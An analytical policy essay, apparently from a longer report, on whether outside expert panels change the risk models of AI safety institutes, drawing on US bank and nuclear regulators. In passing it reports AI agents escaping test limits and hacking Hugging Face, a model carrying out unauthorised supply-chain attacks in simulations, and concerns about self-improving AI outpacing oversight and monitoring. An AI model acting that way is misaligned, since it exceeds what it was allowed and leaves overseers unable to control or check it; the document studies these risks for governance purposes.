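Forty assessments are too few to be confident about this. The 95% confidence interval for the structural effect runs from about −3 to 53 percentage points, so the panel might have had no effect. With 160 assessments and the same rates, the interval would run from 11 to 39. Not all of the American centre's 40-plus evaluations would have had a full risk model, so one institute might need years to get a clear answer. Several institutes could get one sooner by using the same design and pooling their counts, which they could share without revealing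 any secret pathway.

An institute might reasonably refuse to leave a dangerous AI model unreviewed for an experiment. The three-month delay reduces this concern, since every assessment eventually reaches the panel. The institute could also send urgent cases straight to the panel and exclude them from the test, but the results would then not cover the cases that matter most.

A harder problem is that staff carry over what they learn from one model to the next. If the panel points out in January that AI increases the number of would-be attackers, staff will probably add that link to their other models in February, including those the panel hasn't seen. Both groups then improve, and the test understates the panel's influence. The institute could check for this by looking for changes in the second group that match earlier comments in the log. Staff may also work more carefully because they know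 a panel could read any of their assessments. This would improve the first saved copies in both groups, so the test wouldn't detect the effect at all.

The test measures whether a panel changes a model, but not every change is an improvement. A panel could, for example, persuade an institute to add a pathway that doesn't exist. The third view is also difficult to test within one institute, because researchers can't randomly assign an institute to a government. If institutes in several countries ran the same test and panels changed models in only some of them, researchers could at least examine whether differences in how governments treat their advisers explain the results.

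## Which powers and working conditions let a panel change a model

A government that wants its advisers to change a risk model has to decide what they may see, whether anyone must respond to them, what to publish, whom to appoint and how much time to pay for. Optimists think good choices on these five conditions can make a panel influential. The third view is that a government that dislikes the advice will find a way around the rules. No experiment seems to have separated the effects of the five conditions, but American bank and nuclear regulators have consulted outside experts long enough to provide some evidence.

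### Access to the risk model

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It designs a hypothetical recession, uses models to project each bank's losses, and checks whether the bank would have enough capital left. In the first test, in 2009, 10 of 19 banking companies fell short by a combined $185 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). A mistake in the models could therefore force a sound bank to raise billions or let a weak one pass.

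In April 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) announced a Model Validation Council of outside experts. The council had six members in October 2024, all university professors, according to the Federal Reserve's *Model Validation Council* page. The Federal Reserve's *Approach to Supervisory Model Development and Validation* explains that the council advises on how the Federal Reserve validates its supervisory models, but the validation itself is done by full-time employees who play no part in building them. Each year these employees assess every model's assumptions, theory and methods.

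A professor who thinks the staff check a model of mortgage losses badly can therefore suggest a better check, but the staff, not the professor, might then find a cause of default that the model omits. The Federal Reserve says it wants the council to improve its checks, which fits the view that panels improve models, and to strengthen confidence in the checks' independence, which fits the view that panels lend authority.

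The employees have far better access than the professors, and they still missed things. In 2015 the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General found that they had been unable to validate changes modellers made late in the yearly cycle. Only a few reviewers had the expertise to review certain models, and the reports to managers did not make clear what the reviewers had been unable to check. An outside panel that reads only such reports could easily conclude that someone had examined the whole model.

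In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed much wider access to its stress-test models. It asked the public to comment on the models, and planned to do the same for future scenarios and any important change to a model, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025). Any economist could then look for a cause of losses that the models had missed. The banks could too, and they know their own loans well, but they have an interest in finding only the mistakes that make them look weak.

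An AI safety institute could not publish a detailed model of how someone might build a biological weapon. It also has gaps in its knowledge, and a panel with full access to its files would have the same gaps. The British institute has no legal power to require a company to hand over an AI system. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest system in September 2026. Later that month, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked American developers to withhold new systems from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

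The AI Security Institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading systems, even when the companies cooperate, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both statements could be true if companies describe their methods only in general terms. A panel would then have trouble judging any risk pathway that begins in training, such as a system that learns to behave well only during tests.

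However, panels may not need the most sensitive figures to find a structural mistake. In the invented example of biological attacks, the number of would-be attackers would be secret, but the formula that multiplies it by two percentages would not have to be. An expert could see from the formula alone that, in the model, AI affects the attackers' success but not their number. This works less well when the pathway itself is secret, for instance if the institute has learned of an unpublished way to make a pathogen.

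### The reactor committee's public letters

Congress gave the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards its legal powers after the government disregarded its advice. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee told the Atomic Energy Commission in an internal report that it lacked the information to judge whether the reactor could run safely, but the commission still issued a conditional construction permit.

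In 1957 Congress required the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review every application for a commercial reactor and made its reports public, except where they contained classified information (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*). The committee now has up to 15 experts and reports directly to the commissioners who head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It reviews the staff's draft safety evaluation of each proposed reactor. If it recommends a change, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will do or why they disagree, and the commissioners settle any remaining dispute.

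Several of its reports changed what designers or regulators assumed about accidents:

- **Connecticut Yankee, 1964.** The committee raised the possibility that a control rod, which slows the nuclear reaction, could shoot out of the core. Designers of large water-cooled reactors then made changes to prevent this.
- **Emergency planning, 1966.** The committee complained that too little thought had gone into what to do after an accident. The regulator eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans.
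- **Grand Gulf, in the 2000s.** The committee wanted the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi River, which runs near the site. The staff asked the applicant for more analysis and put it in the final evaluation.
- **NuScale, 2020.** The committee found a new small reactor safe enough to approve but listed several risks it wanted to see again. One was that cooling water could lose its boron, which helps to keep the reactor shut down, and that the nuclear reaction could then restart. The company's next design dealt with this.

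The Grand Gulf case comes closest to a change in a risk assessment, because the regulator's own document contained a new analysis afterwards. In the other case, NuScale changed its reactor. That may be the better result for safety, but it does not show that the regulator's staff saw the risk differently.

The public letters and replies make all four cases much easier to trace than anything the British AI board has done. A reader can find the objection, the answer and the later change. The record doesn't show what the staff would have done without the committee. Bowen and colleagues are also sympathetic to the committee. They interviewed current and former members, and Meserve used to chair the NRC.

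The committee reported that the NRC had fully carried out, or planned to fully carry out, about 85% of the committee's recommendations from the 2023 fiscal year and would partly carry out the rest. Like the FDA's agreement with its advisers, this figure does not by itself show influence. Since 2000, the NRC has issued six early site permits, which approve a location before a company applies to build there. The committee recommended action on only one of them.

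A duty to reply is most useful when the advised body disagrees with its panel. If the EU's AI Office had to answer a critique of its hacking tests in writing, it could still reject the critique, but it would have to give a reason that outsiders could check against later events. The office could still give a vague reason. The NRC's commissioners add some pressure because they read both sides and make the final decision. Nobody has that job when an AI safety institute disagrees with its panel.

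### Secrets in an open process

The reactor committee also deals with company secrets and, occasionally, classified material. Over four recent fiscal years, 55% of its meetings were fully public, 7% were fully closed, and the other 38% had an open part and a closed session on confidential company information, according to Bowen and colleagues.

An AI safety institute could split its meetings the same way, perhaps with a larger closed part. Members could discuss in public whether a risk model should allow for attackers switching from one company's system to another's, and then discuss in private how an unreleased system performed.

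Security clearances let members read classified evidence, but they divide a panel if only some members have them. A cleared member might learn from an intelligence report that the institute has left out a whole class of attackers, and be unable to explain this to uncleared colleagues. Members would need a separate agreement to see a company's trade secrets, which a clearance doesn't cover. The EU panel's 60 members have each signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission, but that has not given all of them access to company documents.

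The British government avoided part of this problem by putting security officials on its AI board. Giving a few outside scientists security clearance would take longer, but it would give the institute people who could read the evidence and criticise the agencies that supplied it.

### What the president could take away

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the reactor committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, also requires the committee to focus on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

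The committee kept working after the order. In September 2025 it held a public meeting on the restart of Palisades, a closed nuclear plant in Michigan with cracks in its steam generator tubes, and residents phoned in with their worries. The committee found the restart plan sound but told the NRC's staff how to deal with the cracking.

The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page now lists reviews of new reactors and of proposed safety standards as the legal minimum. The commissioners can refer other matters to the committee. If they hold the committee to that minimum, it would review an old plant like Palisades only at their request.

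By March 2026 the NRC was also planning a rule titled "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", with a target date of 30 June, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The rule would amend regulations including those on renewing existing reactors' licences. The NRC classed it as a "direct final" rule, which skips the usual draft stage.

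The committee's work could reasonably be trimmed. Bowen and colleagues think it adds little when a company wants to build another copy of an approved reactor. They would let the committee decide which reviews to decline, and they want to preserve its independence because the administration has challenged the NRC's. A committee that chooses its own cases can skip routine reviews and keep the awkward ones, which the government might drop.

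The order is good evidence that the wording of a law matters. The statute protected the committee's reviews of new reactors, but Trump could target everything Congress had left to the regulator. The British AI board has no known basis in law, so ministers could remove all its functions at once. The EU's panel is much safer because the AI Act provides for both the panel and its alerts.

### Company ties

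The five conditions can conflict. The people who know most about advanced AI often work for the companies that build it, have invested in them, or hope to sell them something.

Matt Clifford, the first vice-chair of the British board, is a venture capitalist. The public had no official list of his interests for most of his first year on the board. DSIT's *Response* (2024) shows that the science department published one on 10 October 2024, the day it answered a Freedom of Information request. The department withheld the value of his shareholdings.

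*Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, which DSIT updated in February 2025, lists about 40 direct investments. They include Helsing, which makes AI for the military, and Faculty, an AI company whose shares he had sold by then. He also ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. When Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities in January 2025, he agreed not to make new AI investments and to stay out of decisions in which he had a financial interest. The declaration lists no such terms for his seat on the institute's board, though the government may have agreed some privately.

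The list also seems to have been incomplete. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford had not publicly declared several AI interests, including a place on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million investment fund. In October 2024 the Hakluyt role did appear in the public register of ARIA, the research funder he chaired (ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024)), but it is not in the department's later declaration.

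Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, accepted much stricter terms. He sold his shares in Anthropic and two other AI companies at their value on the day he took the job, so he could not profit from any later gains (DSIT). Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Indian Express. Few experts would accept such an expensive rule for a part-time advisory role, so applying it to every board member could greatly reduce the number of candidates.

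ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed Clifford as vice-chair of the institute's board in January 2026. On 2 September he announced that he was joining Anthropic, whose systems the institute tests. Officials had already agreed terms under which he could stay on as ARIA's chair, but he resigned from that post on 6 September, after MPs objected. The science minister then set out the terms for his last two months at ARIA in a letter to Parliament, which does not mention the institute's board (McDonald, 2026). Nobody has alleged that Clifford did anything improper (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*).

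The terms at ARIA relied mainly on recusal, which means leaving the room when a conflict arises. In her letter to the AI minister, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal. It works fairly well when a decision concerns one company, such as a contract with Anthropic, but badly for a risk model, which affects many companies at once. If an institute sets a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, it applies to every developer, so an adviser who works for one of them has an interest in the threshold even when nobody mentions that company.

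American advisers have similar ties. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI tsar, sits on the council.

The EU bars employees of AI providers from its panel, but not people who test AI systems for a living. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk, who has worked at METR. All three organisations study or test advanced AI systems. These members know from experience how a test can mislead, which the AI Office needs to know when it asks about evaluation methods. But an evaluator could gain from advice that calls for more outside testing, or for its own kind of test. The Associated Press notes that evaluators also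 depend on the goodwill of developers, who can limit their access or stop using them.

This conflict is milder than a job at Anthropic, and readers can take it into account because the Commission publishes the members' declarations. According to the European Commission, most of the panel works in academia, so evaluators could not win a vote on their own.

### One expert on several panels

Yoshua Bengio advises the British institute, sits on the EU's panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. If all three groups warned of the same danger, a minister might treat the warnings as independent, even though Bengio could have persuaded all three.

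Suppose an institute thinks there is a 20% chance that some pathway is real, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that support from one well-informed panel should triple the odds. After one panel the odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. After three independent panels they are

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = \frac{27}{4}$$

or 87%. If the second and third panels only repeated what a shared member told them, the institute should have stayed at 43%.

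Shared members can also cause shared omissions, much as one careless worker can disable two backup pumps in a reactor. If each of three independent panels has a 30% chance of missing a pathway, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. If in half of all cases the panels simply follow the same person, the figure becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.16$$

so the pathway escapes all three panels about six times as often.

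In October 2026, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed a call for an international body to oversee the containment of advanced AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign. He argues that recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). An institute that heard from three panels that all included Bengio might never hear LeCun's argument from someone who believes it.

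The usual argument for letting people serve on more than one panel is that few are qualified. This has some merit, since even the Federal Reserve, which checks models of ordinary bank loans, had trouble finding enough specialists for certain models. Shared members can also bring useful ideas from one panel to another, as far as confidentiality allows.

But the Commission appointed 60 experts, almost none of whom are known to sit on the British board. The shortage of experts is probably real for narrow subjects, such as detecting deception in an AI system, and much less serious for general criticism of a risk model. A statistician who had never worked on AI could have noticed that the invented model of biological attacks kept the number of attackers fixed.

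One member out of 60 is also unlikely to determine what the EU's panel concludes. Bengio probably has more influence on the smaller British board, and still more on a report he leads the writing of. Governments could reduce the problem with little effort by publishing each adviser's other panel memberships and asking at least one reviewer who sits on none of those panels to read the assessment before seeing anyone else's comments.

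### The problem of pace

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the AI system could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the system. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Indian Express.

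A board that meets on fixed dates would probably have missed this. The full reactor committee meets roughly ten times a year, and a board on that schedule has about a 16% chance of meeting within a given six-day period. For a board that meets four times a year, the chance is about 7%. The British board may meet more often, or its members may comment by email, but the government has not published its timetable.

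The reactor committee works much more slowly. According to Bowen and colleagues, its reports on eight recent projects that combined a construction permit with an operating licence came an average of two and a half months after the staff finished their drafts. Its members are part-time and may work no more than 130 days a year. In the 2023 fiscal year, 12 members and the equivalent of 23 full-time staff produced 22 reports, which cost $5.4 million. This $5.4 million is more than half the annual budget of the American AI centre, but only about 6% of the British institute's.

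Even the EU's panel, which can take up a subject on its own initiative, has not been especially fast. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The Commission convened the panel for a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, more than two months later. The delay is understandable, since the panel's members had been appointed only about six weeks before the attack.

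Panels that have too little time to assess each new AI system can review the risk model between releases and leave the assessment of each system to the staff. Most of an institute's assumptions about attackers will be the same for the next system as for the last. If a panel spends three months in the autumn arguing that the model should include a wider pool of attackers, the staff can apply the new structure within six days the following April.

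The reactor committee has already saved time this way. It took 3.1 months to report on Hermes, a new type of reactor, and 1.4 months to report on Hermes 2, which used the same type. It could rely on its earlier work and concentrate on what had changed.

A risk model may need important changes after the panel has reviewed it. If a new AI system can do something the model doesn't cover, staff may add a pathway in a hurry without outside criticism. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General recommended that the central bank decide in advance which late changes are important enough to need independent validation. An AI safety institute could do the same by keeping two or three panel members on call to review any pathway that staff add or remove. Parameter changes could wait for the next meeting unless they pushed an estimate past a threshold.

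The government also partly decides how quickly a panel can act. The institute may have tested Mythos for some time before the announcement, and a panel with the same early access could have started then too. When the panel started would have depended less on Anthropic's timetable than on whether the institute had told its advisers that the system existed.

### The British, American and European arrangements compared

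The table rates each arrangement based on public information. The US entry is the consortium around the American centre, because the government experts in the TRAINS Taskforce are not an outside panel.

| Condition | British board | American consortium | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the risk model | Unknown; no published right | Unknown; no published right | Partial; can request company documents through the Commission, but only three members read them |
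| Duty to reply | None known | None known | Partial; covers refused requests for information, but not ordinary advice |
| Publication | Poor; no advice or minutes | Poor; no meeting records as of May 2026 | Good; opinions are public, with exceptions for secrets |
| Independence | Mixed; officials and an investor among the first members | Poor; AI companies can join | Fairly good; no employees of AI providers, but the Commission chooses who does each task |
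| Time | Unknown | Unknown | Partial; pay only for tasks the AI Office requests |

The EU does best on every condition, though its rules have barely been tested. Its clearest gap is that the AI Office has not promised to answer the panel's advice on evaluation methods in writing. The office could easily make that promise, and the NRC's staff already answer the reactor committee this way.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need legislation to force companies to share their systems. But the institute could already publish its board's terms of reference and reply to the board's advice. The American centre would also have to resume publishing its assessments so that outsiders could compare them with a panel's advice.

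## What published AI risk assessments show of outside advice

Since 2023 the British government has published several accounts of the risks from advanced AI. They differ in which dangers they cover and in their estimates of how serious those dangers are. If outside panels changed the AI Security Institute's risk models, their advice might explain some of these differences. The clearest evidence would be dated advice followed by a matching change, which the American reactor committee's letters often provide. Nothing that clear has appeared for AI, so outsiders have to rely on the order of events and on what ministers and officials have said about their sources.

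### The renaming of February 2025

In autumn 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote mostly about cyberattacks and biological threats. The institute's founding document, published that November, listed more risks, including harms to society (such as biased outputs) and the loss of human control over AI systems.

Peter Kyle changed the list in February 2025, when he renamed the institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said his department's other work covered. He also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models from any source, open or closed.

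Dropping one kind of harm and adding another is a structural change, at least in the institute's public account of what it assesses. Kyle explained the change by saying that the public expected such an institute to work on security. He didn't mention advice from its board.

The change may have been smaller in practice. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology press release announcing the new name, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". The new team on AI-generated abuse images seems to contradict this, but it could be true of the main tests. The institute also kept some of its research on society. At the end of the year, it was still studying how AI influences people.

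Kyle's letter refers to outside experts once, when it cites the International AI Safety Report on dangers from AI models themselves. His written statement to UK Parliament contains the same passage. But loss of control had been on the institute's list for more than a year before the first full edition of the report came out in January 2025. Kyle also presented the work on loss of control as already under way, saying in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control".

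The international report therefore can't have added this pathway to the institute's list. It gave the minister a respected source to cite for the pathway, as the second view predicts. It might also have made staff think the danger more likely, but Kyle's letter contains no estimate of that likelihood from before or after the report.

There is weaker evidence of the board's own influence. Kyle mentioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the board's vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had written for the government, but he cited it for the technology's "extraordinary potential", not for its dangers.

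### Numbers from the institute's own tests

The AI Security Institute published a much more detailed account, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of leading AI models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects as cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

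Most of the findings are measurements. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AI models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier, and could often finish software tasks that take a person an hour. The institute's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safety rules on almost any subject, compared with minutes for earlier models.

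These results move a risk estimate in opposite directions, because better hacking skills raise an attacker's chance of success and stronger safeguards lower the chance that the attacker gets any help. Both would change the parameters of a risk model that already included skills and safeguards.

One of the numbers soon changed. In December the institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. With newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If AI can now complete tasks of length $L_0$, and that length doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it can complete tasks of length

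$$L(t) = L_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

A task length of one hour grows to eight hours in two years if it doubles every eight months, and to about 28 hours if it doubles every five months. The two forecasts share the same structure, but a government planning its cyber defences would want to know which is right.

This is the clearest parameter change in the British documents. The number fell because the institute ran its own tests on newer models, which it would presumably have done without anyone's advice. A board member could still have suggested the tests themselves, or the idea of measuring skill by the length of a task.

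### The letter of 29 November 2026

The *Trends Report* raised only modest concern about AI systems acting on their own. The institute had found early signs of the abilities this would require, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model it tested had behaved harmfully or spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly. Less than a year later, the institute's directors were much more worried. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Burnham read to MPs, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

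The directors' main concern was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. If AI systems eventually do this work without people, each generation will design the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times reported that the directors thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

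The danger could begin before AI does all of the research. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the letter, AI systems produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, so companies ask other AI systems to do the checking. Errors that those systems miss can then affect the next generation of models.

Suppose a company's staff can check 100 experiments a week and its AI systems run 80. If the number of experiments doubles every six months, the systems will run 320 a week after a year, and staff will be able to check only 31% of them, though people might still choose every research project. The company could have a second AI system check the other 69%, but if that system has the same blind spots as the first, it will miss many of the same errors. Reactor analysts had the same problem with backup pumps that fail together.

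Faster research also affects the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that AI could improve faster than anyone can measure its abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards. An institute that needs three months for an assessment can keep up if new models arrive once a year, but if they arrive every two months, its assessment will describe a system that companies have already replaced.

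The public documents don't show whether the institute's risk model already linked AI's research ability to the speed of later progress, so this could be a structural change (adding the link) or a parameter change (adjusting it). The *Trends Report* covered autonomous behaviour, but an institute can study a subject for years before including it in a calculation.

The letter's evidence is better documented than its authorship. According to Inc. Russia, the directors relied on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. At Anthropic, AI did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher oversaw almost six eight-hour workdays of AI work each day, about twelve times as much as at the start of the year.

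The companies that the institute assesses had the most visible outside influence on the letter. They can tell the institute things that no university professor could, but they also have reasons to distort the figures. A company might exaggerate how much AI does to impress investors, or understate it to avoid regulation. The directors acknowledged that many of the figures came from developers' own estimates. They also mentioned several factors that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data.

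The independent research organisations are harder to classify. One that sends the institute its results may change a risk model as much as a board member would, but it isn't a panel. Some of its staff may also sit on panels elsewhere, as several AI testers do in the EU.

### What else happened in 2026

The AI Security Institute had plenty of reasons to change its mind apart from anything its board said. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without permission, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. (In a supply-chain attack, hackers tamper with software that their targets will install.) The institute also published an incident report about AI agents that had acted without authorisation during one of its own cyber tests. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

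The prime minister learned of another result just before he spoke. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, had solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. Staff had planned to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Henry de Zoete, the director, said they had expected it to last much longer. The institute tested a version released before the public one, without the usual barriers against cyberattacks, so the result is a better measure of the model's skill than of what an ordinary customer could do.

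In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham cited his conversations with the institute and with the leaders of AI companies as the sources for his warning about self-improving AI. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Neither the announcement nor Inc. Russia's summary of the letter mentions an advisory board.

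The lack of any mention of the board is weak evidence against its influence. The AI Security Institute's letter (2026) is only four pages long, and officials writing to a prime minister seldom list everyone who commented on a draft. A journalist summarising the letter would be even less likely to name them.

Bengio would probably accept the letter's conclusion too, since he has warned about loss of control for years. But the letter would look much the same if the directors had never spoken to him, because the tests, the incidents and the companies' figures all support its conclusion, and both Bengio and the institute's staff could read about most of them.

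### The panel behind the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives outside experts a more direct role. Bengio and the other experts who write it have full discretion over the text. A panel of national and international nominees provides technical comments on drafts. A nominee can tell the writers that a claim about biological weapons goes beyond the evidence, but the nominee's government can't veto the passage.

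In this arrangement the panel reviews work by other outsiders. Its members see the full draft, including the reasoning, which is more than the British board is known to see. This lets them object to missing pathways as well as doubtful numbers.

The list of harms changed between editions. The January 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the concentration of the AI market and the gap between countries in AI research. The February 2026 edition dropped these sections, added one on risks to human autonomy, and kept cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs.

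This structural change alters which harms the published assessment covers. The writers wanted to concentrate on newer risks from the most advanced AI, but it isn't clear how much the panel influenced that decision. Nominees may have complained that the first edition was too broad, or they may have argued unsuccessfully for keeping the missing sections.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which writes comparable reports on global warming, publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts together with the authors' replies, so readers can see who asked for a change and whether the authors agreed. No such record seems to exist for the International AI Safety Report. Publishing one should be easier than publishing the British board's minutes, because the report relies mainly on research that anyone can read.

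The British institute may even have nudged the report towards its own priorities. It provides the report's secretariat, and Kyle had told it to stop working on bias a year before the report dropped its section on the subject. But secretariats arrange meetings and circulate drafts, and nothing public suggests that this one chose the report's subjects. Many researchers had also shifted their attention to the most advanced systems during 2025, which could explain both decisions.

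### The European meeting of October 2026

The EU's scientific panel held its special meeting on 9 October 2026, about four months after its members were appointed. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered recursive self-improvement, incidents in which people had lost control of models, and "monitorability" (how well people can follow what an AI system is doing).

The three subjects are steps in one pathway. As AI systems take over more of the research, people find it harder to see what the systems are doing, so an incident such as the Hugging Face attack goes unnoticed for longer. A panel that agreed on this sequence could recommend that the AI Office add it to its account of systemic risk. It could also suggest a threshold, such as a minimum share of a system's actions that a developer must be able to explain.

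The panel's legal powers suit only part of this agenda. A qualified alert is easiest to write about a particular model, so the panel could fairly easily send one about a system that had already escaped its limits. Self-improvement and monitorability concern the whole industry, so advice about them would more naturally take the form of an ordinary opinion, which the AI Office doesn't have to answer.

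The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, lists no opinion or alert from the meeting. Four weeks is a short time for 60 part-time experts to agree on a text, and the Commission could have published one elsewhere or withheld it to protect companies' secrets. So far it is clear only that the panel discussed the subject. The discussion will change a risk model only if someone at the AI Office acts on it.

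Seven weeks after the meeting, the British institute's directors wrote to Burnham about one of the same subjects. Bengio advises both bodies and could have brought an argument from Brussels to London. More likely, the panel and the institute were both responding to the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic's figures on AI research.

### Advisers who join the staff

Experts can also influence an institute by going to work for it. The British government named Paul Christiano to its board, and about seven months later, in April 2024, the US commerce secretary appointed him head of AI safety at the American institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the British institute that year and became its chief scientist.

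Joining the staff removes most of the obstacles that advisers face. An employee can see the risk model, attend the meetings where colleagues decide what goes into it, and run a test when others disagree. An employee who works 220 days a year also contributes as much time as about 37 board members who each give six days.

Hiring is therefore a serious alternative explanation for any change in an institute's risk model. Suppose the American centre now gives more weight to AI systems that deceive the people testing them. Christiano worked on such problems long before he joined, so he could have brought the idea with him without any panel suggesting it. Robert Budnitz made a similar move in 1978, from the Lewis group to the nuclear regulator's research office.

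A board may still deserve some of the credit. Experts who serve on one get to know the staff and may later apply for a job, or recommend a student who does. If a former board member is hired and adds a pathway to the model, the board contributed to that change without ever advising on it. The before-and-after test described earlier would not detect this, because the former adviser would be working on the assessments in both groups.

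Hiring critics also has drawbacks. New employees depend on the institute for their salary and promotion, and after a few years they may accept its assumptions as readily as their colleagues do. They also can't criticise it in public. An institute that hires its best critics gets better staff, but it needs to find new critics to check their work.

### What nobody can conclude without minutes

The table grades each change by its effect on the published assessment, whoever caused it.

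| Document or event | Change | Kind of change | Visible trace of an outside panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming of the British institute, February 2025 | Bias dropped, a team on crime added | Structural | None |
| Kyle's letter, February 2025 | New citation for an existing pathway | Procedural | Cites the International AI Safety Report |
| *Trends Report* and the figures of February 2026 | Doubling time for cyber tasks cut from eight months to under five | Parameter | None |
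| Letter to Burnham, November 2026 | AI research becomes a main reason to fear loss of control | Structural or parameter | None in the published accounts |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Several harms dropped, human autonomy added | Structural | The panel commented on drafts, but its comments aren't public |
| EU panel's special meeting, October 2026 | No published assessment | None visible | The meeting's date and subjects |

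It would be easy to read the last column as proof that panels don't matter. How much a missing trace reveals depends on how likely an influential panel would be to leave one. Let $P$ be the probability, before anyone looks at the documents, that a board has changed a risk model, and let $q$ be the chance that such a change would leave a visible trace. Suppose also that a board without influence never leaves one. If no trace appears, the probability becomes

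$$P' = \frac{P(1 - q)}{P(1 - q) + (1 - P)}$$

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the board influences the assessments. If the board's minutes were public, its influence might leave a trace 80% of the time, and finding none would lower the observer's estimate to 17%. If the board publishes nothing, the chance of a trace might be only 10%, and finding none would lower the estimate only to 47%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the lack of any trace in the British documents should hardly change anyone's opinion of the board's influence.

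The same silence prevents the government from claiming success. The board might have urged the institute in 2024 to study how AI could speed up AI research, two years before the directors warned Burnham about it, which would be strong evidence for the first view. It might equally have met twice that year to discuss recruitment, or seen the letter only at the same time as the press. Or a member might have argued unsuccessfully that the warning was exaggerated, in which case the board had access but little influence.

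Even a list of the board's meeting dates and subjects would show whether the board discussed self-improving AI before the institute began testing for it.
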